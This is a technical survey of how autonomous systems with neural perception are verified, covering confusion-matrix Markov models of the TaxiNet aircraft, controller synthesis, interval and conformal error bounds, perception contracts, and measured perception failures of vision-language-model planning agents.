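One matrix for all pictures averages over conditions that may differ greatly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* splits the Boeing pictures by lighting. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% on the bright pictures and 54% on the dark ones. Among dark pictures taken from an aligned aircraft at the centre, TaxiNet labelled 499 correctly and 621 with the right position but the heading "left". Among the bright ones, it labelled 964 correctly and made this error on 44.

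The analysis treats 20 steps under one condition as a block. For each starting state, it computes the probability of failing within the block and the probability of ending in each state without failing. If b₁ and b₂ hold the failure probabilities of two blocks, and A₁ holds the first block's probabilities of ending in each state, then the two blocks in sequence fail with probabilities b₁ + A₁b₂. The analyst computes each block once and can then combine blocks in any order.

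The next table shows the probability of failure over 40 steps. The aircraft starts aligned at the centre with at least 90% probability, and the remaining probability goes to the worst possible starting states.

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Single matrix for all pictures | Single matrix for all pictures | 30.7% |

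The single matrix gives a figure ten times too high for a bright day and slightly more than half the true figure for a dark day. The order of the blocks also matters, because an aircraft that is badly placed at the end of the dark block starts the bright block in that position.

The probability of failure can be bounded even if nobody knows the order of the blocks in advance. Suppose every kind of block fails with probability at most ε from any starting distribution in some set, and the distribution of aircraft that survive the block is also in that set. Then k blocks in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 3% and ten blocks, the bound is 26%, though it is not tight.

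The same method works when the condition is the shape of the road. In a model of a small race car that estimates its position from laser distance measurements, each track segment has its own matrix. The probability of failure was 33.8% for four left turns in a row and 6.9% for four right turns. A designer could use this result to restrict the car to clockwise tracks until the network and controller improve.

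### Computing the controller from the matrices

The methods so far check an existing controller. In the matrix for TaxiNet, more than half of all "left" labels are wrong, but the controller responds to each of them as if it were right, so a different controller would probably do better. DeepDECS uses the matrices to compute the controller. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues introduced it in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems* (2022), and a longer version followed in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024).

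The running example is a mobile robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. A network takes the other agent's relative position, speed, direction and rate of turning, and labels the situation "collision course" or "clear". The controller receives this label and the results of one or more run-time checks, then decides whether the robot drives on or waits and looks again. One check passes if the network's top probability, after temperature scaling, is at least 0.8. Another passes if no small change to the input would change the label.

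Unlike the taxiing system, DeepDECS keeps the inputs that fail a check and gives them a matrix of their own. With the confidence check alone, 49,000 test cases gave these counts:

| True situation | Check | Labelled "collision course" | Labelled "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| | failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| Clear | passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| | failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

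DeepDECS computes the probability of each combination of label and check result, given the true situation. For example, when the robot is on a collision course, the classifier labels the situation "clear" and the check passes in 180 of 5,621 cases, or 3.2%. A program then adds these probabilities to a model that the designer wrote for a robot with perfect perception.

The value of the check shows up in a simplified version of the robot's decision. At each look, another agent is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. Waiting takes five seconds, after which the robot looks again. If it always drives on, it collides 20% of the time. Four possible controllers compare as follows:

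| Controller drives on when another agent is nearby | Collisions | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 0 s |
| If the label is "clear" | 2.8% | 2.3 s |
| If the label is "clear" and the check passed | 1.2% | 4.0 s |
| On a random 17% of "clear" labels, ignoring the check | 1.2% | 12.6 s |

A controller without the check must wait three times as long to be as safe as one with it, because it cannot distinguish trustworthy labels from doubtful ones.

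DeepDECS searches for such controllers automatically. For each combination of label and check result, it varies the robot's probability of waiting in steps of 0.1. PRISM evaluates each candidate. DeepDECS discards those with less than a 90% probability of a journey without collisions, and keeps every controller that no other beats on both safety and travel time. The designer then picks from this list.

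Calinescu and colleagues also prove that for every controller that uses the network's labels, some controller with perfect perception can achieve the same results. A designer can therefore stop before training a network if no controller with perfect perception meets the requirements. They also prove that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, because its errors appear in the matrices and the controller can do the opposite of what the check suggests.

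The second case study is an alert system for drivers of partly automated cars, who must be ready to take over. A network trained on driving-simulator data classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller then chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts to limit both risk and nuisance over a 45-minute trip. There were too many candidate controllers to try, so a genetic algorithm searched for good ones. The search took five hours on five processors.

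In both studies, controllers that used a check came closer to what perfect perception would allow, and using both checks brought only a small further gain. Calinescu and colleagues also computed controllers as if the network were always right. In simulation, the results of these controllers differed from the predicted ones, and in the driver study none of them met both limits. This is the clearest evidence in the two papers for putting the matrix into the model, though the matrices reflect the network's errors in operation only as far as the test data resemble operating conditions.

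DeepDECS controllers have no memory of earlier labels, so a robot that has seen "collision course" twice and then "clear" acts as if it had seen only "clear". Calinescu and colleagues rejected the alternative, a POMDP, because the available tools could not handle several limits and objectives at once. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS in a different way, by computing a new controller during operation whenever the network changes.

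### Stand-ins for the network and the camera

A confusion matrix requires labelled pictures from every state. An older approach gathers data only where the system fails. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, start with a controller designed for perfect perception and use a search program to look for simulated runs in which it fails. They group the perception errors from those runs into clusters and fit upper and lower limits to each cluster, which gives a simple model that returns a range of possible readings for each state. They then design a new controller that works for every reading in the range, and repeat these steps until the search finds no more failures. In a lane-keeping task, 11 failing runs were enough, and the final controller relied much more on the car's heading and somewhat less on the camera's estimate of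 its distance from the centre. In a braking task, the final controller used the estimated distance to a row of traffic cones only when it fell below 16.5, whereas the first controller used it from 25. From the failures, the researchers also learned that the network did badly when a broken-down car had nearly the same colour as the cones. The method needs little data, but it assumes zero perception error wherever it has found no failure, and a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. Because the model contains ranges instead of probabilities, it can't be used to calculate how likely a failure is.

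In recent work, Akinwande and colleagues replace only the camera and keep the real network in the loop. They train an image generator to produce the picture the camera would take, given the state and a few physical quantities such as the lighting. Each quantity has a range, and the verifier tries to prove that the controller is safe for every combination of values in these ranges. It first samples runs to look for failures, then computes bounds on everything the system could do from the remaining starting states. On an emergency-braking task with an existing generator, it showed every part of the state space to be either safe or containing a failure, whereas the best earlier verifier left 38% undecided. With colour pictures and the new generator, it decided more than 80%. This kind of verifier covers the worst case within the stated ranges, including errors that repeat at every step, which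 a confusion matrix treats as an unlikely coincidence. The guarantee applies to the generated pictures, so it carries over to a real camera only if the generator reproduces what that camera would record.

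## When does a safety figure from such a model hold in the real system?

The taxiing aircraft's 0.98% probability of a heading failure by its second decision is a result about a Markov chain. It carries over to the real aircraft only if several assumptions hold:

- The error rates that the testers counted are close to the true ones.
- The error rate is the same at every position that the model treats as one state.
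- A wrong label at one step does not make a wrong label at the next step more likely.
- Light, weather and surroundings in operation resemble those in the test pictures.
- The tables for the controller and the aircraft's movement include everything that these parts can do.

Engineers have standard methods for the tables. If positions in one cell lead to different next cells, the model lists all of them and the analysis uses the worst case. The assumptions about perception are harder to guarantee.

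### Intervals in place of single probabilities

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, deal with sampling error and variation within a state together. They replace each measured probability with an interval. A model checker then computes the lowest and highest probability of safety that any values within the intervals can produce. Their example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when its detector reports the obstacle. The model divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and computes an interval for each bin in three steps:

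1. It counts how often the detector found the obstacle in that bin and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval, a cautious kind of confidence interval for a proportion.
2. It fits a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve of detection probability against distance, to the data from all bins. It then takes the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within the bin.
3. It widens the interval by this difference on both sides.

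Each bin needs a higher confidence level than the one wanted for the whole model. With 20 bins and a target of 95%, each bin needs 99.75%, so that the chance of any interval missing the true detection rate is at most 5%. If the detector found the obstacle in 80 of 100 pictures, the 99.75% interval runs from about 65% to 90%, compared with 71% to 87% for a 95% interval.

The confidence interval must be widened because it covers only the average over the bin. In one of the two case studies, a synthetic detector has a detection probability of 50% at 35 metres and 38% at 40 metres. A bin from 35 to 40 metres needs 12 percentage points of widening on each side, and a bin from 30 to 40 metres needs 24. Narrower bins need less widening, but they contain fewer pictures, which makes their confidence intervals wider.

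Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability. If testers repeatedly collected new data and built a model each time, then at a 95% confidence level, at least 95% of the models would give a range that contains the true probability of safety. That range could run from 20% to 60%, so the guarantee does not show that the car is safe. The proof assumes that the detection probability varies within each bin by no more than the fitted curve does. They report that this largely held in their tests.

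The toy classifier shows a case where this assumption holds and, with one change, a case where it fails. In the cell from 2 to 3, the classifier returns the wrong label up to 2.2, so its average error is 20%, although the error at any single position is either 0% or 100%. A logistic curve fitted to its labels is almost a vertical step at 2.2, and the widened interval runs from 0% to 100%. This interval is correct but uninformative, so the designer has to split the cell. Now suppose that the classifier also misread a strip from 3.4 to 3.6. An S-shaped curve cannot dip and rise again, so it would change little between 3 and 4. The error interval for that cell would stay well below 50% and miss the 100% error in the strip.

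### Automatic braking

In both case studies, the car starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and must stay more than 5 metres from it. With the synthetic detector, the range from the full method contained the true probability of safety at every bin width. Without the widening step, the range contained it only for very narrow bins.

The other study used YOLO11, a neural object detector, in the CARLA driving simulator. The researchers recorded 181,000 images during 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times, and the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true collision probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The full method's range was consistent with this at every bin width, while a model with single estimates instead of intervals was wrong at every width. Confidence intervals taken directly from the logistic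 regression failed for narrow bins, although they had worked almost perfectly for the synthetic detector.

This is good evidence that single estimates can mislead and that both corrections matter, but it comes from one controller and one obstacle, a red Toyota Prius. When the bins were wide, the ranges for the synthetic detector were also too wide to be much use for approving a system.

The intervals may also be too narrow. The 500 approaches yielded about 360 pictures each, so a bin 5 metres wide contains roughly 4,300 pictures, eight or nine from each approach. The Clopper-Pearson formula treats all of them as independent. If the detector tends to miss the obstacle in several neighbouring pictures, the bin holds closer to 500 independent observations, and a correct interval would be about three times as wide. The proof also assumes that successive detections in operation are independent.

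### Errors that repeat

In the toy cell from x = 2 to x = 3, a model that uses the average error rate of 20% gives three wrong labels in a row a probability of 0.8%. At x = 2.1, however, all three labels are always wrong. Position causes these errors, so smaller cells solve the problem. Knowing the exact position does not help with errors whose causes are outside the modelled state, such as a dirty lens or low sun.

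*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) handles such causes by giving each tracked object a hidden true-or-false property, "detectable". The property changes at random between steps, with fixed probabilities, and affects only the chance of detection. In one of the paper's examples, a laser scanner fails to detect a car, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light.

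If a detector misses 20% of the time and its misses come in runs averaging ten pictures, a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9. Three misses in a row then have probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%, compared with 0.8% if misses were independent.

The same calculation applies to the guard on the taxiing aircraft, which aborts after rejecting ten readings in a row. If the aircraft hardly moves between readings, the next picture will look much like the last. The table shows how this similarity affects the chance of an abort. The guard rejects 17.9% of pictures overall in every row.

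| Chance that another rejection follows | Average length of a run of rejections | Ten rejections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 17.9% (independent pictures) | 1.2 pictures | 3 in 100 million |
| 50% | 2 pictures | 1 in 2,900 |
| 90% | 10 pictures | 7% |

A confusion matrix doesn't record the order of the pictures, so nobody can tell from it which row is closest to the truth. To find out, a tester would need pictures in the order the camera took them. An abort is harmless, but if the guard keeps accepting pictures that the network misreads in the same way, the aircraft keeps steering in the wrong direction.

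Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) suggest that the length of gaps in detection can matter more than the overall error rate. When one vehicle followed another, collisions became rarer as detections became more frequent, but the length of the gaps had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, a vehicle could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

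*The missing link* (2021) builds this into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It separates errors in single images from the harmful sequences they form, and links the two with a formula for each operating condition. For example, repeated errors in the position of an oncoming car can produce a wrong estimate of its speed, and the vehicle may then turn left in front of the car. Rain can cause such errors in several images at once, so multiplying the error rates for single images would give the wrong result in rain. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) uses a similar idea during operation. Its monitor links the state of each perception module, working or faulty, to its state at the next moment, so evidence of a fault carries forward.

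If the designer adds a hidden condition to the states of the POMDP, the planner can use it too. After one or two failed detections, the planner's belief shifts towards the bad condition. Another look then has little value, and slowing down becomes the better choice.

### Light that lasts

Lighting is a cause of error that lasts over many steps and that testers can label. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, the model that uses a single matrix for all pictures treats the light as if it changed at random at every step, so its failure probability fits neither a bright day nor a dark one.

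The error also affects short sequences. When the aircraft was aligned at the centre of the taxiway and TaxiNet got the position right, it gave the wrong heading "left" in 4% of bright pictures and 55% of dark ones. If half of all taxi runs take place in bright light and half in the dark, and the light stays the same during each run, the probability of three wrong "left" labels in a row is 16% in the dark and almost zero in bright light, for an average of 8%. If the light instead changed at random at every step, the probability would be 2.6%.

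Separate matrices account only for the dependence that comes from light. Within each condition, the model still draws every label independently, even though two dark evenings may differ. The paper assumes that the condition and the discrete state together determine each label's probability, and it leaves gradual changes for later work.

The rule for blocks in unknown order also gives weak guarantees when one of the conditions is bad. For any mixture of bright and dark blocks of 20 steps, the smallest workable failure bound the researchers report is 30.6% per block, or 67% over three blocks. For bright blocks alone, a suitable starting distribution gives a bound of 1% per block, or less than 10% over ten blocks. The model race car never fails on any number of consecutive straight segments if it starts from a suitable position.

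### Checking the model in a new place

These models do not automatically apply to an airport whose pictures are not in the test set. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes a check before deployment. Testers build an interval model from data in one environment and verify it. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within the old intervals.

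For each discrete state, the Bayesian calculation starts by treating every probability distribution over the possible estimates as equally plausible. It updates this belief with the counts from the new data and draws many sample distributions from the result. The confidence for that state is the share of samples that lie inside the old intervals. The final claim might be that, with 70% confidence, the system reaches its goal in the new place with a probability of at least 60%. Wider intervals raise the confidence but lower the guaranteed probability.

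The researchers tested the check on a simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint whose position it estimates with noise. The confidence was between 65% and 78% in four data sets from the unchanged environment. It was 0% in ten environments where they had shifted the estimates by 2.45 or more, and the agent's success rate there had fallen from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The check clearly separated the changed environments from the unchanged one, but these are easy cases. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not classify those environments conclusively, and a designer would need the check most for shifts of that size.

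They also report the median confidence over all states, which can hide local changes. Up to 287 of the model's 576 states could have zero confidence without lowering the median, so it would hardly move if the change affected only a small region like the toy classifier's misread strip. The lowest confidence of any state would reveal such a change, but the researchers found this number unstable because some states had very few data points. They suggest concentrating the check on the states that matter most for the verification result.

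The guaranteed probability depends heavily on cell size. In a separate comparison, halving the cell width from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low figure from an interval model may therefore result from a coarse grid rather than a dangerous system.

The second test used Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must swing back and forth to get up a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a picture. The researchers verified a success probability of 99.9% for a car starting at position 0.2 at top speed, with the goal at 0.45. At that speed the car is about four steps from the goal, so the result gives little information about long runs.

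### Error bounds for a whole run

A designer can avoid the independence assumption by counting whole runs instead of pictures. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) computes a bound on the error in the network's estimate that holds throughout a run with 95% probability. A reachability analysis then computes every state the system could reach if all errors stay within the bound. The analysis allows any pattern of errors, including the same error at every step.

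The size of the error depends on where the system is, so Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions and compute a separate bound for each. A run's score in a region is its largest error there. Suppose 1,500 recorded runs all pass through a region, and the permitted 5% is split equally among seven regions. The bound for that region is then the tenth-largest score. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because each run contributes only one score per region.

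A genetic algorithm chooses the borders of the regions. It starts with 1,000 random divisions, keeps the better half, and combines and alters these to replace the rest. A division scores better if its bounds are tight in regions that the system visits often and early, because early errors have more time to grow.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car with blurred pictures and on a simulated race car that measures distances with a laser scanner. They compared it with an earlier method whose bounds vary by time step instead of by region. The table gives the runs with the smallest reachable sets, since a smaller set means a more precise analysis.

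| System | Bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 |
| | by time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Race car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 |
| | by time step | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 |

On Mountain Car, the simpler system, the sets were 21% smaller than with the earlier method but took five times as long to compute. With only two regions, they were much larger. On the more realistic race car, regions helped only a little. The sets were nearly the same size with both methods, and the main improvement was in the guaranteed distance from the wall, which rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres.

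The computing times are long because the analysis branches whenever the reachable set touches two regions or the controller may choose either of two actions. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches. When they allowed at most 100 branches per step instead of 300, the race car's guaranteed distance stayed the same and the computing time fell by about half.

The 95% figure applies to runs under the same controller whose starting positions come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and it is an average over those positions. If 4% of starts lead through a region where the network always fails, all of those runs may be unsafe without violating the guarantee. A designer who changes the controller needs new recordings, because the system will then visit different states.

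### Perception contracts

An error bound determines which labels an agent may receive in each state. For instance, if TaxiNet's estimate is never off by more than 1 metre, an aircraft 2 metres left of the line can receive only the labels "centre" and "left". A perception contract is a set of permitted outputs for each state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it relative to an invariant set, a set of safe states that a suitable controller never has to leave. The contract must satisfy two conditions:

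- Conformance: in every state of the invariant set and every listed environment, the network's output is one of the permitted outputs.
- Correctness: whichever permitted output the controller receives, the next state is again in the invariant set.

Suppose the toy agent must never go beyond 2.5. It moves right by 0.25 when it receives A and left by 0.5 when it receives B. The contract permits only A up to 1.9, either label from there to 2.25, and only B beyond 2.25. An agent that receives A is at 2.25 or below, so it moves no further than 2.5. An agent that receives B is above 1.9, so it ends up above 1.4. The agent therefore stays between 0 and 2.5, even if it receives the wrong label every time it is in the misread strip.

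The classifier with its border at 2.2 satisfies this contract. A retrained classifier with its border at 2.24 would also satisfy it, so the designer would not need a new proof. A border at 2.3 would break the contract, because an agent at 2.28 would receive A and move to 2.53.

For a camera network, researchers can prove correctness but can only test conformance to a contract on data. They have used contracts this way for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. A contract also gives no probability of failure. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* names this as the main drawback, because if the network occasionally breaks the contract, the designer learns nothing about how dangerous the system is.

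Miao and colleagues use contracts during operation, when the true state is unknown. They invert the contract so that it maps each output of the network to the set of states that could have produced it. A Bayesian neural network, which returns a spread of answers instead of one, learns these sets from data. The controller then acts as if the system were in the riskiest state of the set. For a car following another, this might be the state with the shortest distance between them.

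Miao and colleagues tested the method in simulation on cruise control systems that use two neural networks, YOLO to detect the car in front and LaneNet to detect the lane. In 45 scenarios with different weather and roads, the uncorrected system violated its safety requirement. With the correction, it stayed safe in 33 of them (73%), and trips took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to learned sets that did not fully conform, and nobody has proved that these sets conform.

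### Which failures each tradition catches

| Source of failure | Exactly known network | Measured error rates | Perception contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread strip at a fixed position | Included | Averaged over the cell | Covered if the contract permits the wrong label there |
| Same error at every step | Included if it depends on the modelled state | Treated as a coincidence, unless the model has a hidden condition | Covered |
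| Dirty lens, rain, low sun | Missing, unless a sensor model adds them | Included in proportion to their share of the test pictures | Covered in the listed environments |
| Error that never occurred in testing | Included if the weights cause it | Probability zero, or a small upper limit with intervals | May break the contract unnoticed |
| New surroundings | Missing | Missing without new data | Missing without new tests |
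| Form of the result | Bounds on reward or safety | Probability of failure | Proof of safety, if the network conforms |

The exact approach depends on the network receiving the true state. Suppose the toy agent gets its position from a satellite receiver that may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. At x = 2.25, the exact model predicts B, but the receiver reports a position below 2.2 a quarter of the time, and the agent then receives A. The network's weights determine the label for every reported position, so a designer who measures the distribution of the receiver's errors can calculate the probability of each label at each true position without collecting labelled examples there. Because a satellite receiver's errors usually last for several readings, the model also needs a hidden variable for the current error.

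Akinwande and colleagues extend the exact approach to camera images by using an image generator to model the camera. For each small cell of starting states, their program bounds the pictures the generator can produce, then the controller's actions on those pictures, and finally the resulting states. The bounds do not cover a crack in the lens or a vehicle that the generator never learned to draw. Testers can find such failures only by taking pictures with the real camera, and they need many pictures to estimate how often a rare failure occurs.

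## How often do current agents fail on perception, and what reduces it?

Many agents built in 2025 and 2026 use a general vision-language model instead of a purpose-trained classifier to check whether each fact in the planner's model is true in the current image. The error rate depends heavily on which fact is being checked. Strong models can tell almost without error whether one coloured block rests on another, but they misjudge whether a cabinet is open or a cup is within reach more than one time in ten.

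### From a fact to a question

The planner's model defines types of fact, such as open(x) and holding(x). A program fills in the objects in the scene to list every possible fact, for example open(cabinet) and holding(bowl). In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) turn each fact into a question with a fixed template, so holding(bowl) becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?". They send each question to a vision-language model with the current picture. The facts that get a "yes" form the planner's starting state, and all others count as false.

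The questions continue while the plan runs. They cover each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which should hold after it. If an answer differs from what the planner's model predicts, the program repeats every question and makes a new plan.

A plan may depend on many such answers. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that 86.7% of answers were right on a single-armed robot with 11 possible facts, and 98.5% on a two-armed robot with 13. If errors were independent, all the answers for one picture would be right 21% of the time on the first robot and 82% on the second. Planning success was well below the accuracy for single facts, partly because one wrong fact can make a plan fail. In tests by Merler and colleagues, an episode can require up to 120 answers. If each were 99% accurate and errors were independent, all 120 would be right only 30% of the time, though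 not every wrong answer affects the plan.

Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, give the example of a kitchen robot that has to put away milk. Its perception model estimates a 60% chance that the top shelf is clear and a 95% chance that the bottom shelf is. If the robot treats both shelves as clear, it may push the milk into a jar on the top shelf. A planner that accounts for the chance that the top shelf is blocked chooses the bottom one.

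The planner's rules can also correct the answers. Suppose the model gives 70% to "the milk is on the counter" and 60% to "the milk is in the fridge". Rounding each to yes or no makes both true, which is impossible. If the two facts are treated as independent, the probabilities are 42% for both, 28% for the counter only, 18% for the fridge only and 12% for neither. Azran and Keren remove the impossible case and rescale the rest to 48%, 31% and 21%. Their program then keeps the most likely states, as the household program of Azran and colleagues did. The total probability of the kept states equals the true chance that the right state is among them only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

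### A planner with facts against a model on its own

Merler and colleagues compared this use of a model with letting the model choose the actions itself. They used 75 tasks in Blocksworld, where the camera shows everything, and 75 in a simulated household, where the robot sees only part of a room. They screened 21 open models and tested the best five, which have 27 to 78 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of tasks solved.

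| World | Model supplies facts to a planner | Model chooses actions itself |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 46% | 9% |
| Household | 5% | 34% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 showed the same reversal between the two worlds. The planner's poor result in the household came mostly from wrong answers about preconditions. When the model wrongly answered "no", the planner could not find a plan, and when it wrongly answered "yes", the robot kept attempting an action it could not carry out. Reminding the model of the failed attempt hardly helped, and neither did letting it reason before answering.

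The 34% is not evidence of good perception, however, because household tasks follow familiar routines and a model can often guess the next action from the text alone. When Merler and colleagues retested one model with blank pictures, its success rate stayed at 24% on household tasks but fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld, where the model has to see how the coloured blocks are arranged.

Both methods also received information from the simulator about objects out of view. Azran and colleagues removed this information in their household tests with GPT-4.1. When the model chose its own actions, it solved 20.0% of the simple tasks, 7.1% of the medium ones and 33.3% of the hard ones. The planner with true-or-false facts did better on the simple and medium tasks, and the planner with probabilities did better at every level. On the hard tasks, the program called the planner 1.9 times per task with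 probabilities and 10.3 times without them. Much of the planner's trouble in the household tests therefore seems to come from treating doubtful answers as certain.

Other comparisons favour the planner more clearly, including the household tests of Albinhassan and colleagues. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) tested five ways for a model to write the planner's input from several camera views, and found them more effective than end-to-end planning. The main remaining errors were omissions. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) describes how object-detection errors in an earlier system, VILAIN, carry over into the facts about those objects.

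Replacing perception with the truth shows how much of the failure it causes. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark that shares only its name with the model checker, did this for GPT-5.2 on 45 tasks. The language model planned from a list of visible objects, which came from one of four sources:

| Source of the object list | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Simulator, complete | 74.0% |
| Simulator, 20% of objects dropped at random | 72.0% |
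| Simulator, 40% dropped at random | 64.0% |
| Vision-language model | 62.0% |

Perception errors account for 12 percentage points of the failure rate here, and 26% of the tasks fail even with a perfect list of objects. The vision-language model did more harm than randomly dropping 40% of the objects because it made systematic errors, which taking another picture does not correct.

Some of the remaining failures are errors in predicting what actions do. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) found that 15 models could recognise a static scene but struggled to predict how actions change it. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0 and a smaller model trained for the task scored 45.3, while experts' answers scored 87.0 in a separate study. A symbolic planner has the effects of each action written down, so it avoids this kind of error as long as its model of the actions is right.

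### 560 plans from a model and a solver

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NSDL*, separated the two sources of failure in planning for teams of robots. The input is a picture of a room, an instruction, and a list of the robots with their abilities and number of hands. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters sketches a plan that names the goals that still need action and lists the main steps in order, each with a robot. The model can call an object detector for evidence.

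A solver then turns the sketch into a full plan without using the picture. It adds the steps that follow from the rules, such as opening a cabinet before a robot puts something into it, or handing an object from one robot to another. It divides each step into basic movements and schedules them. If the sketch breaks a rule, the solver returns the reason and the model revises the sketch.

The researchers trained the model on worked examples and tested it on 560 computer-generated scenes from LOCUS-Bench, a benchmark they built. The test included 380 scenes that were harder than the training scenes in what the model had to judge, in the structure of the plan, or both. A simulator replayed each plan. A plan counted as correct only if it was executable, reached every goal and was no longer than a reference plan.

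| Result | Plans |
|---|---|
| Correct | 289 |
| Executable, but a goal unmet | 143 |
| Not executable in the true scene | 109 |
| Longer than the reference | 18 |
| Rejected by the program's own check | 1 |

When the solver received correct sketches, 541 of the 560 plans were right. A model trained on the same examples without the solver had 23.2% of its plans rejected for structural errors, compared with 0.2% with the solver. Nearly all of the 271 failures therefore came from the sketches, and Tan and colleagues describe them as misjudged states.

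Not all of these mistakes are perception errors. Of the 109 plans that could not be executed, 55 took an object out of a closed cabinet without opening it, and 24 used an object that was not in the scene. Another 29 assigned part of a relay to a robot whose fixed arm could not reach, although the input listed the robots' abilities. One left out a step that activates a device. The interface also contributes to the cabinet errors, because the sketch has no place to record where an object comes from and the solver adds an opening step only before a robot puts something in. If the sketch included that information, a solver could add the missing step, provided the model had inferred that the object was inside.

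Most of the unmet goals have a different cause. In 130 of the 143 cases, the model had misjudged which goals still needed action. Over the whole test, it misjudged 230 goals, 91% of which it had never listed. Better evidence did not reduce these omissions. The model never listed 205 goals without the detector, 209 with it, and 227 or 243 with true facts from the simulator, depending on how many facts it received.

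Giving the model the true facts slightly lowered accuracy when their wording differed from the detector's, because the model misread phrases it had not seen in training. When the true facts used the detector's wording, the model recognised every goal that was already achieved, up from 70%, but it missed as many outstanding goals as before. The harder part seems to be working out which objects an instruction covers. A short phase of reinforcement learning raised the number of correct plans from 289 to 316, mainly because the model listed more of the goals.

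On VIKI-L2, a public benchmark, the same design solved 97.0% of the tasks from unfamiliar families. The version without the solver solved 87.1%, and a model that other researchers trained end to end solved 33.3%. Most of the gain over that model thus came from the training examples and method, and about ten points came from the solver. Tan and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

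### Right name, wrong move

*VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models, with 3 to 11 billion parameters, that choose movements without a planner. Each model received pictures along a route and chose the next moves of a drone or a four-legged robot. A move sequence succeeded if it reached the goal without a collision. The study also checked whether the model named the type of obstacle correctly. The middle column below gives the share of all routes on which the model named the obstacle type correctly but its moves failed. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

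| Model | Right name, failed moves | Success when the name was right | Success when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.3% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.4% | 64% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.3% | 68% | 61% |
| Idefics3-8B | 10.4% | 59% | 54% |
| Molmo2-8B | 9.7% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 16.7% | 21% | 26% |

Correctly identifying the obstacle made little difference to the models' success. Their movements apparently depend on other information in the pictures, such as where there is free space. A wrong label matters more in an agent with a symbolic planner, because the planner bases its decision directly on the label.

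Hu and colleagues warn that the shares don't show what caused the failures. Even when the name is correct, the moves may still fail because the model misjudged a distance or ignored the particular user's needs. When both are wrong, the wrong name may not be why the moves failed.

### A check before each step

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a precondition check to programs that carry out recurring tasks on a computer. Ordinary code sets the order of steps, and neural models handle what depends on the screen, such as finding the "File" menu. These programs go wrong when the screen is not in the state the code assumes. For example, if a pop-up covers the window, a click has no effect and every later step acts on the wrong page.

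Before each step that changes something, a vision-language model receives the task, the step, the reason for it, the current screen and the steps so far. It answers in one word whether the step should run now. The program computes a score for blocking the step from the probabilities of the possible answers. If the various spellings of "no" have a total probability of 0.60 and those of "yes" 0.20, the score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The program blocks the step if the score reaches a threshold. The plain yes-or-no questions of Merler and colleagues are equivalent to this check with a threshold of one half.

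To choose the threshold, the designer tests the check on runs whose outcome is known, without letting it block anything. Any step it would have blocked in a successful run counts as a wrong block. The designer decides what share of successful runs the check may interrupt, then takes the lowest threshold that stays within this limit, since a lower threshold catches more errors. The scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities, because the designer sets the threshold from counted outcomes.

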